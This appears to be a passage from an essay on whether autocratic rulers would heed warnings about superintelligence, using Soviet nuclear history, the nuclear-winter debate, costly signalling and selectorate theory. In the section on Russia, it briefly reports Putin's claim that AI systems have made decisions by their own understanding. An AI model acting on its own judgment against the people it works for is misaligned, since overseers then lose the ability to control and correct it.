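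A ruler can mistake a correct warning for a trick, as Stalin did before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Winston Churchill had sent him a message that April about German troop movements. Stalin had some reason to be suspicious, because Britain was fighting almost alone and would have gained a great deal from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. The head of Soviet military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, knew what Stalin thought and labelled many reports of a coming invasion as likely British disinformation. Stalin also dismissed similar warnings from Soviet spies who had no connection to Britain.

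An American warning about superintelligence would face the same objection. The United States leads in AI, so a halt would keep its rivals behind. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, voiced this suspicion in August 2024, when he told the cabinet that the powerful countries would one day create an AI agency like the one for nuclear energy and use it to forbid others from going past a certain point. He concluded that Iran should master the technology quickly.

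Rulers also need some scientists more than others. Stalin let Trofim Lysenko destroy Soviet genetics, and the country's leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison. Stalin treated physicists far better because they were building him a bomb. AI researchers today are more like the physicists, and a government that wants powerful AI will listen to them. But their standing depends on what they can build, so a researcher who tells the ruler to stop building risks losing it.

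After the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, and several colleagues drafted an article warning that a war with such weapons could end all life on Earth. A minister sent it to Nikita Khrushchev and other leaders, but it stayed secret. Around the same time, Georgy Malenkov, the prime minister, said in public that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation. His colleagues objected that this was defeatist, since Marxist doctrine held that only capitalism would perish, and he had to retract it within weeks. Khrushchev used the remark against Malenkov when forcing him out the following year, but moved towards a similar view once in charge. David Holloway describes the episode in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

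The Soviet Union's most trusted scientists got their warning through to its leaders, and the first leader to repeat it suffered for it. The warning seems to have mattered eventually, but the country kept building hydrogen bombs for decades. Soviet leaders concluded that they had to avoid a nuclear war and that they needed a large arsenal to do so.

Matthew Evangelista argued in *The Paradox of State Strength* (1995) that outsiders and independent experts find it hard to reach the leaders of a centralised state, but that those leaders can act quickly once persuaded. No court or legislature would have stopped Khrushchev from changing his policy, whereas if scientists persuade an American president, Congress may still block the change or the next president may reverse it.

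### The anti-ballistic missile treaty

Evangelista's main evidence comes from arms control, including the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles. The reasoning behind the treaty was that if one side builds defences, the other has to build more missiles to get through them, and a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first. American scientists worked this out in the early 1960s and presented it to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control, and in a smaller Soviet-American study group.

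The Soviet government did not at first accept the argument against missile defences. When President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in 1967, Kosygin was indignant at the suggestion that defending one's people could be wrong. A few weeks later Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership in favour of a joint halt to missile defences. The party refused to let him publish the argument. In 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty based on it.

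In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista credits much of this change to contacts among scientists, and Emanuel Adler, writing in Haas's special issue, traces how American ideas about arms control spread to Moscow. They are probably right that the scientists made the idea available and respectable. But the Soviet missile defence system around Moscow was also working badly, and in 1969 the United States decided to deploy its own. Even a Soviet general who had never heard of the theory could see that his country might lose a race in missile defence. The scientists were urging a course that Soviet leaders already had other reasons to take, as is often the case when expert advice succeeds.

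### Nuclear winter

The debate over nuclear winter in the 1980s is the closest precedent for a consensus on superintelligence. It too concerned a catastrophe that nobody had observed and that scientists could study only through models. Scientists also made the unusual argument that a surprise nuclear attack could be against the attacker's own interests, because its people might starve even if the attack succeeded completely and nobody retaliated.

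Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the possibility of a nuclear winter in 1982, when they calculated how much smoke the fires of a nuclear war would produce. Soot from burning cities and forests would absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise, some of it to heights where rain could not wash it out. The ground below would darken and cool, and crops would fail far from any explosion.

Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated the size of this effect in a December 1983 article in *Science*, usually known as TTAPS from the authors' initials. For wars of several thousand megatons, they found that light could fall to a few percent of normal and inland temperatures could drop to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, a small fraction of the superpowers' arsenals, could have serious effects if the bombs fell on cities. Their simple model treated the atmosphere as a single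 column of air, with no winds, no seasons and no oceans to supply heat, and they acknowledged that the sea would moderate the cooling near coasts.

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war might trigger the climatic catastrophe, and urged both sides to cut their arsenals below it. Critics replied that the models could not support any such threshold because the outcome depended heavily on which targets burned and in what season. Drafters of an AI treaty face the same problem in setting limits on training compute.

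Soviet scientists could check the American findings themselves. In 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere and ocean at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Their slow computer limited them to a very coarse grid, but the model included winds, which TTAPS lacked. It also produced cooling of tens of degrees over the northern continents. Aleksandrov presented the results that autumn at a conference in Washington, which included a discussion by satellite with scientists in Moscow.

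The Soviet result was less independent than it looked. Aleksandrov had worked in the United States, he and Stenchikov had adapted an American climate model, and they used American estimates of how much smoke a war would produce. If those estimates were wrong, both countries' models would be wrong. But a Soviet leader could now hear the result in Russian from members of his own Academy, who could say they had run the calculation themselves.

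The chain of influence that Haas describes was also in place by 1985. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy, led a committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war and edited a book on its climatic effects. He also advised Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that March. That summer, Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles.

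In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, Gorbachev said that Russian and American models had shown that nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth. He called this knowledge "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality, to act". This is strong testimony for advocates of an AI treaty, because the leader of a closed state says that a scientific model of extinction, which his own scientists had confirmed, helped to move him.

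There are good reasons to doubt that the nuclear winter theory moved Gorbachev much. He was speaking some fifteen years later, in an interview about the environment, to which he had by then devoted a foundation. Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the fullest history of the subject, found that the theory reached a huge public but did little to change nuclear policy. Vladislav Zubok's *A Failed Empire* (2007) explains the change in Soviet policy mainly by other causes, such as Gorbachev's own outlook, the cost of the arms race and the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant.

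Soviet leaders also already understood the danger well. In interviews published in *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (Hines et al., 1995), a senior general recalled a 1972 exercise in which planners told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When Brezhnev had to press a button as part of the exercise, he turned pale and asked several times whether anything real would happen. By 1982, a year before TTAPS, he had publicly promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It's therefore hard to credit nuclear winter research with convincing the Soviet leadership that nuclear war would be a disaster.

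In an interagency assessment of December 1984, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet government to keep its nuclear forces as they were and to use nuclear winter as propaganda against American deployments. They thought that if Soviet officials took the theory seriously, those officials would demand an exceptionally high standard of proof, because the theory would undermine Soviet military doctrine. The analysts underestimated how much would change under Gorbachev, but their reasoning about proof was sensible. It probably applies to any government deciding whether to give up a weapon because of a model's predictions.

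Some Americans suspected that the warning about nuclear winter was a Soviet trick. Leon Gouré, an analyst of Soviet affairs, told Congress in 1985 that Soviet scientists were largely repeating Western results for political ends. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who had defected, later claimed that the KGB had invented nuclear winter to stop NATO from deploying missiles in Europe. Nobody has corroborated this, and the original calculations came from Crutzen, Birks and the TTAPS group. Russian or Iranian officials will find it easy to suspect a foreign plot behind American warnings about AI, given that people in an open society suspected one behind the work of their own country's scientists.

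Accepting the science did not determine policy either. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was a real possibility, and argued that this strengthened the case for deterrence and for President Reagan's planned missile shield. An American or Chinese defence ministry could easily accept that uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone and ask for more money to build a controlled one first.

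The consensus then weakened just as Soviet policy was changing. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published better simulations, which included the oceans and allowed rain to remove more of the smoke. They found much milder cooling, closer to a nuclear autumn, and called the original apocalyptic conclusions very improbable. Models in the 2000s, some of which Stenchikov helped run, again projected severe, long-lasting cooling. If Gorbachev's policy had rested on the 1983 results, his generals would have had a strong argument for reversing it in 1986.

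Nuclear winter research most likely gave Gorbachev, who already wanted to cut arsenals, another reason to do so and a respectable way to explain himself. Chernobyl probably influenced him more. Officials first told Moscow, wrongly, that the reactor was intact, so Gorbachev learned how unreliable their reports could be as well as how dangerous radiation was. Within five months of the accident, the Soviet Union had signed an international convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents. The leadership was persuaded faster by an accident at home than by a scientific model, but this is not encouraging for AI, because the first serious accident may not be small.

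### What Russia says

Russian officials today talk about AI mainly as something that other countries may use against them. Kirill Dmitriev, who runs Russia's sovereign wealth fund and serves as a special envoy of President Vladimir Putin, replied on X to the American executives' calls for a slowdown in September 2026. "You can't put the genie back in the bottle," he wrote (Karymova, 2026, *Глава РФПИ высказался о возможности замедлить развитие ИИ*). He denied that anyone could do anything about the danger, though not that it existed. A leader who accepts this view has no reason to hold back, however frightened he is.

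Putin has been less consistent. At the Valdai forum on 1 October he said it would be very good to work out rules for AI in time, in the interests of all humanity, according to RT's *Путин* (2026). Sputnik's *普京：世界尚需学会与人工智能共存* (2026) reported that in the same appearance he said technological progress could not be stopped, and that there were already recorded cases of AI making decisions according to its own understanding. He mentioned military uses as a particular risk. He has clearly heard some version of the warning, but he went on to predict that algorithms would take on more responsibility, and did not suggest that anyone prevent it.

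On 19 November Vladimir Putin met Donald Trump and Xi Jinping at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He said afterwards that all three had broadly agreed to pay attention to certain uses of AI to prevent security threats, according to RT's *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ* (2026).

A week later he spoke to a Russian audience at a conference held by the state-controlled bank Sber. He promised to spread AI to every area of the economy and called for new data centres, with nuclear power plants to supply them. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reported that he warned against excessive prohibitions and said that trying to block technologies "just cannot be done". He dwelt on the dangers that someone abroad might switch off Russia's systems at the press of a button and that foreign models might teach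 Russians foreign values, both of which are reasons for a leader to want more Russian AI.

He also complained about the rising cost of the most advanced models and doubted that they would make money. Russia is well behind in AI, so it would lose less than the United States from a halt that applied equally to everyone. If Putin came to think that he could not catch up, he might find a halt attractive for reasons unrelated to extinction. He gave no sign of this in November.

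The clearest case of suspicion is Russia's reaction to the US renaming of artificial intelligence. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would now call it "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal. Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, described the change as part of an American strategy of technological dominance and as a departure from the principle that humans should keep control over significant decisions.

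Alimov may be reading too much into Trump's choice of words, but the renaming creates a problem for anyone who wants a treaty. Campaigners use "superintelligence" for something nobody has built yet, while American officials now use it for the whole industry, including chatbots. A Russian diplomat who receives a proposal to ban superintelligence might reasonably wonder whether Americans want to ban all AI outside America.

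### What China says

Xi comes closest to saying what treaty advocates want to hear. At the summit in Washington on 24 September, he said that the United States and China had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). In Shanghai in July, he made a similar case for shared rules and technical standards.

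The summit produced two modest agreements. The governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and a communication channel for incidents, which some have compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid without orders, the first country's government would have a chance to explain that before the other retaliated.

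Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Xi asked for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

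Xi's formula does not commit him to much. Every government wants "human control", and a government can believe it will keep control while building the most capable systems it can. At the same APEC summit, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged the region to adopt AI more widely, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He has not said publicly that superintelligence would be fatal to whoever built it.

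He also has reasons to doubt American motives. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders held hands and spoke warmly of each other but left their dispute over chips unresolved. An adviser in Beijing who thinks talk of AI safety is a cover for containment would not have changed his mind that week.

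### What North Korea and Iran say

The two governments that sceptics mention most often have said very little about losing control of AI. North Korean state media mostly cover AI when Kim Jong Un inspects weapons. In March 2025 they reported that he had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones and wanted unmanned equipment and AI to have top priority in modernising the armed forces. No public record shows whether anyone has explained to him the risk of extinction from AI.

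In November 2026, North Korea co-sponsored a Russian draft resolution on AI governance at the UN, along with Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its yearly dialogue among governments. It also calls for technology transfer and stronger digital sovereignty, as RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reported, and it does not cover military uses. So the North Korean government is willing to endorse a body whose scientists have warned of catastrophe, at least when Russia asks and the text promises help in acquiring technology.

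Iran's representative told the General Assembly in February 2026 that the panel must listen to developing countries and that those countries should have impartial scientific guidance. The request fits Khamenei's worry that the great powers will use rules to keep others out. It also suggests that Iran might listen more readily to a panel with an Iranian scientist on it than to an American official.

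### The United States as a hold-out

The United States, the leading AI power, is outside any agreement and intends to stay there. Trump told the APEC leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone hold AI back (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). IANS, which relied on White House press pool reports, quoted him as saying "robust" instead of "globalist". He called the technology "almost completely good" and said that its bad elements needed careful management. In September he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

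Trump cannot blame a lack of information for his position on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia attended his state dinner for Xi, a day after Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had spoken about the dangers of AI at the Security Council. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that same week that AI must remain under human control, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. American scientists can speak freely, and American officials can read everything they say. The step missing from Haas's chain is the last one, in which the leader revises his idea of the national interest.

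If a president with easy access to the experts is not convinced by their warnings, Putin and Kim can treat his judgement as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. They can also infer from his fear of losing to China that he considers AI valuable.

### How the same governments voted

UN votes are a rough check on what governments say in speeches, because a government has to take a position on a particular text. But they are weak evidence of sincerity, since General Assembly resolutions are not binding.

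The Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative had demanded the vote and called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reported that Russia and China voted in favour. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close ties to state institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. If that is accurate, it complicates the theory of epistemic communities, because the ties that may help the nominee carry the panel's findings to the Kremlin may also make it harder to tell the Kremlin anything unwelcome.

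In December 2025, the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted against a United Nations resolution on military AI, although it only arranged informal talks in Geneva. Iran was among five states that abstained. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Explaining its vote against the 2025 resolution, the United States said that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

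| State | Appointing the scientific panel (February 2026) | Talks on military AI (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against |
| Russia | In favour | Against |
| China | In favour | In favour or absent |
| North Korea | In favour or absent | Against |
| Iran | In favour or absent | Abstained |

Russia supported a scientific panel that would place no limits on it, but opposed three days of talks on military AI. The United States and North Korea voted the same way on the talks. Putin has since named military AI as the main area of risk, but the resolution his diplomats brought to the UN in November 2026 does not cover it. Any serious limit on superintelligence would affect military programmes, so the vote on the talks is a better guide than the panel vote to how these governments would respond.

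The Russian resolution passed in committee on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to the UN and 42 according to Russia. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the American delegation objected that the text favoured particular technologies, the British that it lacked consensus, and the European Union that it tried to influence a separate UN process in advance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said that its objections were mostly procedural. Many of the governments that voted against the text had supported the panel in February. They apparently distrusted the sponsor more than the content, and governments on the other side could well oppose a Western draft on superintelligence for the same reason.

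### What makes a warning credible to an adversary

Governments routinely say things that suit them, so a rival learns little from a warning they would give even if they didn't believe it. The political scientist Robert Jervis made this point in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), and James Fearon and others later developed it into a theory of costly signals. A signal persuades when a sincere government would be willing to send it but an insincere one would lose too much by sending it.

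Suppose that an official in Moscow thinks there is a 20 percent chance that American warnings about superintelligence are sincere. Another speech will barely change his mind, because a sincere government and an insincere one would both give it. But if the United States halts its own largest training runs, and he thinks a sincere government would do this half the time and an insincere one only 5 percent of the time, his estimate should rise to about 71 percent. These numbers are invented, but for a given starting estimate, the size of the change depends only on how much less likely an insincere government is to halt than a sincere one.

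By this standard, export controls on chips are a poor signal. They cost Nvidia some sales, but a government that only wanted to stay ahead would impose them too. Halting AI development at home would be a much better signal, because no government would give up its lead merely to make its warnings more convincing. MIRI's researchers put the American lead at around six months in 2025, so a pause of that length could erase it.

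Gorbachev also had to convince Western leaders that he was sincere. When he stopped nuclear tests in 1985, the Reagan administration called it propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and so gave up little at first. He extended the halt several times while the Americans went on testing, and in 1986 Velikhov arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut his army by half a million men without asking for anything in return. Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that these lopsided concessions finally convinced Western leaders, because a Soviet Union that still planned to expand would not have made them.

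A costly signal proves only that the sender believes the warning. Russian officials may well suspect that the Americans are sincere but wrong, so Russian scientists would need to check the evidence for themselves. Nuclear winter is a useful precedent for this kind of checking. AI developers could let foreign researchers use their own tests and computers to rerun the experiments in which safeguards failed. Leaders in Moscow or Beijing would then hear the results from people they already employ. Some of those experiments would reveal things about the models that companies want to keep secret, so sharing them would also be a sacrifice.

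None of the leaders who spoke in Shenzhen offered to slow AI development at home. The agreement on military decisions that Bessent described comes closest to a concession. But both governments have their own reasons to keep humans in charge of their weapons, and neither has explained how the other could verify that it does.

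## What self-interest means for an autocratic ruler

Yudkowsky and Soares are surely right that most rulers want to live. But some rulers already face a violent death, and one who does may decide that a dangerous bet is his best chance of survival, even if he believes the warning.

### Whose survival

Diplomats usually talk about the survival of the *state*, meaning the country and its people. The *regime* is the party, family or army that governs it, and the *ruler* is one man within the regime. These three have different interests, and what is good for one may ruin the others. Bashar al-Assad stayed in office through more than thirteen years of civil war, which killed hundreds of thousands of Syrians and drove about half the population from their homes. When rebels reached Damascus in December 2024, his regime collapsed and he flew to Moscow.

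Selectorate theory explains why ruining a country can be a rational way for its leader to stay in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, distinguishes two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest group whose support he needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition may be millions of voters, but in a dictatorship it can be a few hundred generals, security chiefs and relatives.

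Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in office. If he needs ten million supporters, he can give each only $100, so he does better to build roads and hospitals that they can all use. If he needs 500, he can give each $2 million and neglect the roads. According to *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk by the theory's creators, he has to pay the members of his coalition just enough that they would not gain by defecting to a rival.

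An autocrat who needs only 500 supporters can often pay them surprisingly little. If his successor will also need only 500 and can choose them from millions, an insider who joins a coup may be left out afterwards, so insiders put up with bad government. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, selectorate theory predicts that leaders last longest when they depend on a few supporters drawn from a large pool, though the reviewer suspected that the theory's creators sometimes explained events after the fact. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson argue that leaders find it harder to stay in office in systems where good policy is politically rewarded.

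North Korea in the 1990s fits this account. Famine killed an estimated several hundred thousand to more than two million people, while Kim Jong Il kept paying for the army and its weapons. He died in office in 2011, and his son succeeded him.

Extinction differs from famine, however, because a ruler can feed his generals while farmers starve but cannot protect them or himself from a superintelligence that kills everyone. Selectorate theory gives no reason to think that he would accept extinction as readily as he accepts famine among his subjects. It does suggest that he would tolerate a lesser AI disaster whose victims were mostly outside his coalition, and he may expect that kind of disaster when deciding how much risk to take.

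An autocrat's insiders may also judge the risk differently than he does. If a rival replaced him, many of them would survive and some would keep their jobs, so they have little reason to support a gamble that mainly protects him. Their reluctance would help restrain him if they had the power to stop him.

### Gambling for resurrection

*Gambling for resurrection* means taking a bad bet because the alternative is certain or near-certain ruin. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) applies the idea to leaders who know more than their citizens about how a foreign intervention is going. A leader who ends a failing war may lose office for it. If he fights on, he will probably lose both the war and his office, but he might win and stay in power. Other people bear most of the burden of the extra fighting.

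Company managers can face similar incentives. *Risking Other People's Money*, a paper on executive pay, models managers who risk disaster when they perform badly, even under the best contract investors can write. Investors can reduce the problem by promising a large bonus if the firm survives a disaster, but a manager who has done badly enough forfeits the bonus and gambles anyway. Rewards for joining a treaty have the same weakness, because a ruler who expects to be dead within a year doesn't expect to collect them.

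In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans applied this reasoning to the First World War. He argued that leaders of partly repressive regimes, such as imperial Germany, could expect severe punishment at home for even a modest defeat, so they had little to gain from a compromise peace. In February 1918 Prince Max of Baden asked Erich Ludendorff, the general who then dominated German policy, what would happen if his coming offensive failed. By the prince's account, Ludendorff answered that Germany would just have to perish. The offensive failed, and that November Ludendorff fled to Sweden in disguise. He had been willing to risk the state, but he had a neutral country to escape to, and a ruler would have no such refuge after a catastrophe with superintelligence.

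Alexandre Debs and Goemans argued in a 2010 article that leaders are more willing to make concessions when losing office is less dangerous. Nikita Khrushchev's career is consistent with this. He withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. His colleagues removed him two years later, partly for recklessness abroad, but he retired on a pension. Under Stalin, a politician who fell from power could expect much worse.

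### How much risk a ruler would accept

A simple example can show how much a ruler's own safety matters. Suppose he cares only about surviving the next ten years and sees a 40 percent chance that his enemies will overthrow and kill him in that time. Controlled superintelligence would remove this danger. If he tries to build it and fails, his risk stays at 40 percent.

Call his present risk of death *r*, the chance that his project produces superintelligence *p*, and the chance that superintelligence, once built, kills everyone *c*. If he does not build, he survives with probability 1 − *r*. If he does, he survives with probability

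*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

The second figure is higher than the first whenever *c* is lower than *r*. The project's chance of success, *p*, does not affect the comparison, because a failed project leaves the ruler where he started. He therefore gains by building whenever he thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 40 percent, even if the project is unlikely to succeed.

For instance, suppose the project has a 10 percent chance of producing superintelligence, which would have a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. Building it might raise the ruler's chance of living from 60 to 61 percent, but it would also expose everyone else on Earth to a 3 percent risk of death.

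A secure ruler with only a 2 percent risk of dying violently should refuse the same bet, because it would cut his chance of survival from 98 percent to about 95. He stops building once he thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 2 percent. Both rulers would refuse if they thought catastrophe nearly certain, say 95 percent likely, but only the secure one would refuse at the 5 or 10 percent that many experts give.

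The 40 percent figure is invented, and it describes a ruler in serious danger. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found in a 2009 study that assassins had killed a national leader in nearly two out of every three years since 1950. That works out to an average risk of about half a percent a year for each of the world's leaders, though the count omits many who died in coups. Most autocrats are usually probably much closer to the secure ruler.

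The example also assumes that a failed attempt does not endanger the ruler. Suppose instead that failure adds five percentage points to the threatened ruler's risk of death, perhaps because foreign governments attack him or his generals resent the expense. The limit on *c* then falls from *r* to *r* − 0.05(1 − *p*)/*p*, so it depends heavily on the quality of his engineers.

| Chance that the project produces superintelligence | Highest chance of catastrophe that the threatened ruler accepts |
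|---|---|
| 50 percent | 35 percent |
| 25 percent | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | None (he refuses even if superintelligence would be perfectly safe) |

The secure ruler now refuses to build superintelligence unless his project has a better than 71 percent chance of success, however safe he thinks the technology is. Small penalties for trying could therefore deter rulers who are far behind, including those of most states that sceptics call rogue. They would do less to deter a ruler with a good chance of success. The penalty also has to depend on whether the ruler tries to build. If foreign governments threaten to overthrow him whatever he does, they raise *r* and give him more reason to gamble.

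Old age may make even a secure ruler more willing to risk a catastrophe for the sake of superintelligence. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both then 72, talking about organ transplants and the prospect of living to 150. A man of that age has roughly a three in ten chance of dying within a decade. If he believed that controlled superintelligence would cure the diseases of old age in time to save him, he might accept a risk far above 2 percent. That is a lot to believe, and the calculation leaves out the good years he would lose in a catastrophe. But AI executives do promise dramatic advances in medicine, and an elderly ruler has reason to take those promises seriously.

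Caring about his family can lower the risk a ruler would accept. If the threatened ruler valued his daughter's life as much as his own and expected a coup to spare her, his limit would fall from 40 percent to 20. If he expected the plotters to kill her too, it would stay at 40.

Even a secure ruler might decide differently if he also considers what rival states could build while he holds back.

### What research on dictators shows

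In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how often different regimes started international conflicts. She sorted autocracies by whether insiders could hold the leader to account, and by whether those insiders were civilians or military officers. According to On Wisconsin's interview *Jessica Weeks*, she calls regimes with influential political elites *machines*, those with influential military elites *juntas*, and those without effective checks on the leader *bosses* and *strongmen*.

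Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Weeks argues that civilian insiders are more sceptical of force than the officers in a junta, and that they can punish a leader who starts a foolish war. Nobody can reliably restrain or remove the bosses and strongmen, whom she calls *personalist* rulers. Men who are comfortable with violence are also more likely to gain that kind of power.

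The same difference appears in decisions about nuclear weapons. Earlier researchers had compared democracies with all other regimes and found that regime type made little or no difference. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014) separated out personalist dictators and argued that they are particularly likely to see the bomb as a way to protect their regimes, and face fewer constraints in pursuing it. Only about twenty states have ever made a serious attempt to get the bomb, so reclassifying a few cases could change the size of the effect considerably.

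Other scholars dispute parts of the account. In ISSF's *Roundtable 8-7*, a published discussion of Weeks's later book, Goemans objected that she explains each state's behaviour without considering its opponent's strategy, and he offered a different explanation of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Downes thought she paid too little attention to relations between soldiers and civilians, and gave imperial Japan, Wilhelmine Germany and Nasser's Egypt as examples.

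How personalist rulers would respond to AI risk depends on why they take risks. If they are desperate, a moderate chance of extinction may not deter them. But on Weeks's account, they may take risks because no one can punish them for failure. Saddam Hussein led Iraq into disastrous wars with Iran and over Kuwait and stayed in power after both. A ruler like that is used to other people dying for his mistakes, so a technology that would kill him too might make him unusually careful. Statistics on past wars cannot show whether it would, because losing those wars did not kill everyone.

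Personalist rulers are also bad at large technical projects. Braut-Hegghammer reports in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that they are more likely than other rulers to pursue the bomb and less likely to get it. She studied the inner workings of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes and wrote in War on the Rocks that both regimes were frequently chaotic. To protect themselves, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had weakened the state institutions they later needed to build a bomb. An AI project under such a ruler would probably run into the same problems, unless he could buy or steal a system someone else had built.

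China is the autocracy with the most advanced AI, and it has strong institutions. For decades after Mao, its leaders answered to senior colleagues, much as in the type of regime Weeks calls a machine. Xi has since concentrated power, abolishing the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and starting a third term as party leader in 2022. If that leaves fewer people able to tell him to stop, a Chinese AI programme could combine personalist decision-making with a competent state. But he appears secure, which should make him less inclined to gamble.

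### Fear and pride

Jacques Hymans doubts that leaders make such calculations. In *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, he calls acquiring the bomb a leap in the dark and asks why any state has ever done it. In remarks published by Smith College, he noted that India's elites were debating 34 dilemmas about going nuclear. He said that leaders faced with such complexity stop adding up pros and cons and "look inside themselves for direction".

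The few who then choose the bomb are mostly what Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls *oppositional nationalists*. They see their nation as naturally at odds with an external enemy, which produces fear, and as that enemy's equal or better, which produces pride. Hymans drew this from case studies of leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. Judging by regime type alone would have been misleading in two of these cases. John Gorton, an elected Australian prime minister, wanted a nuclear option, while Argentina's military rulers built up a nuclear industry but, in Hymans's view, did not seek a bomb.

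If Hymans is right, a scientific warning can backfire. A frightened and proud leader learns from it that the enemy is working on something enormously powerful, and the power may impress him more than the warning. Ali Khamenei's 2024 call for Iran to master AI quickly was roughly this kind of reaction.

A ruler's education may also matter. Yukawa's study of leaders between 1945 and 2000 found that those who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. There are prominent exceptions. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, and Assad trained as an eye doctor in London before his forces used nerve gas on Syrians.

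### Mao and nuclear war

Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although Stalin, Mao Zedong and two generations of the Kim family have had them. This is good evidence that even brutal rulers avoid nuclear war, but some of their statements make it less comforting.

At a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, Mao estimated that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then said this was probably too low. *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* quotes him as adding that "it would not be that bad even if it were a half". He said the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, and the population would recover within a century. The speech alarmed his Soviet hosts.

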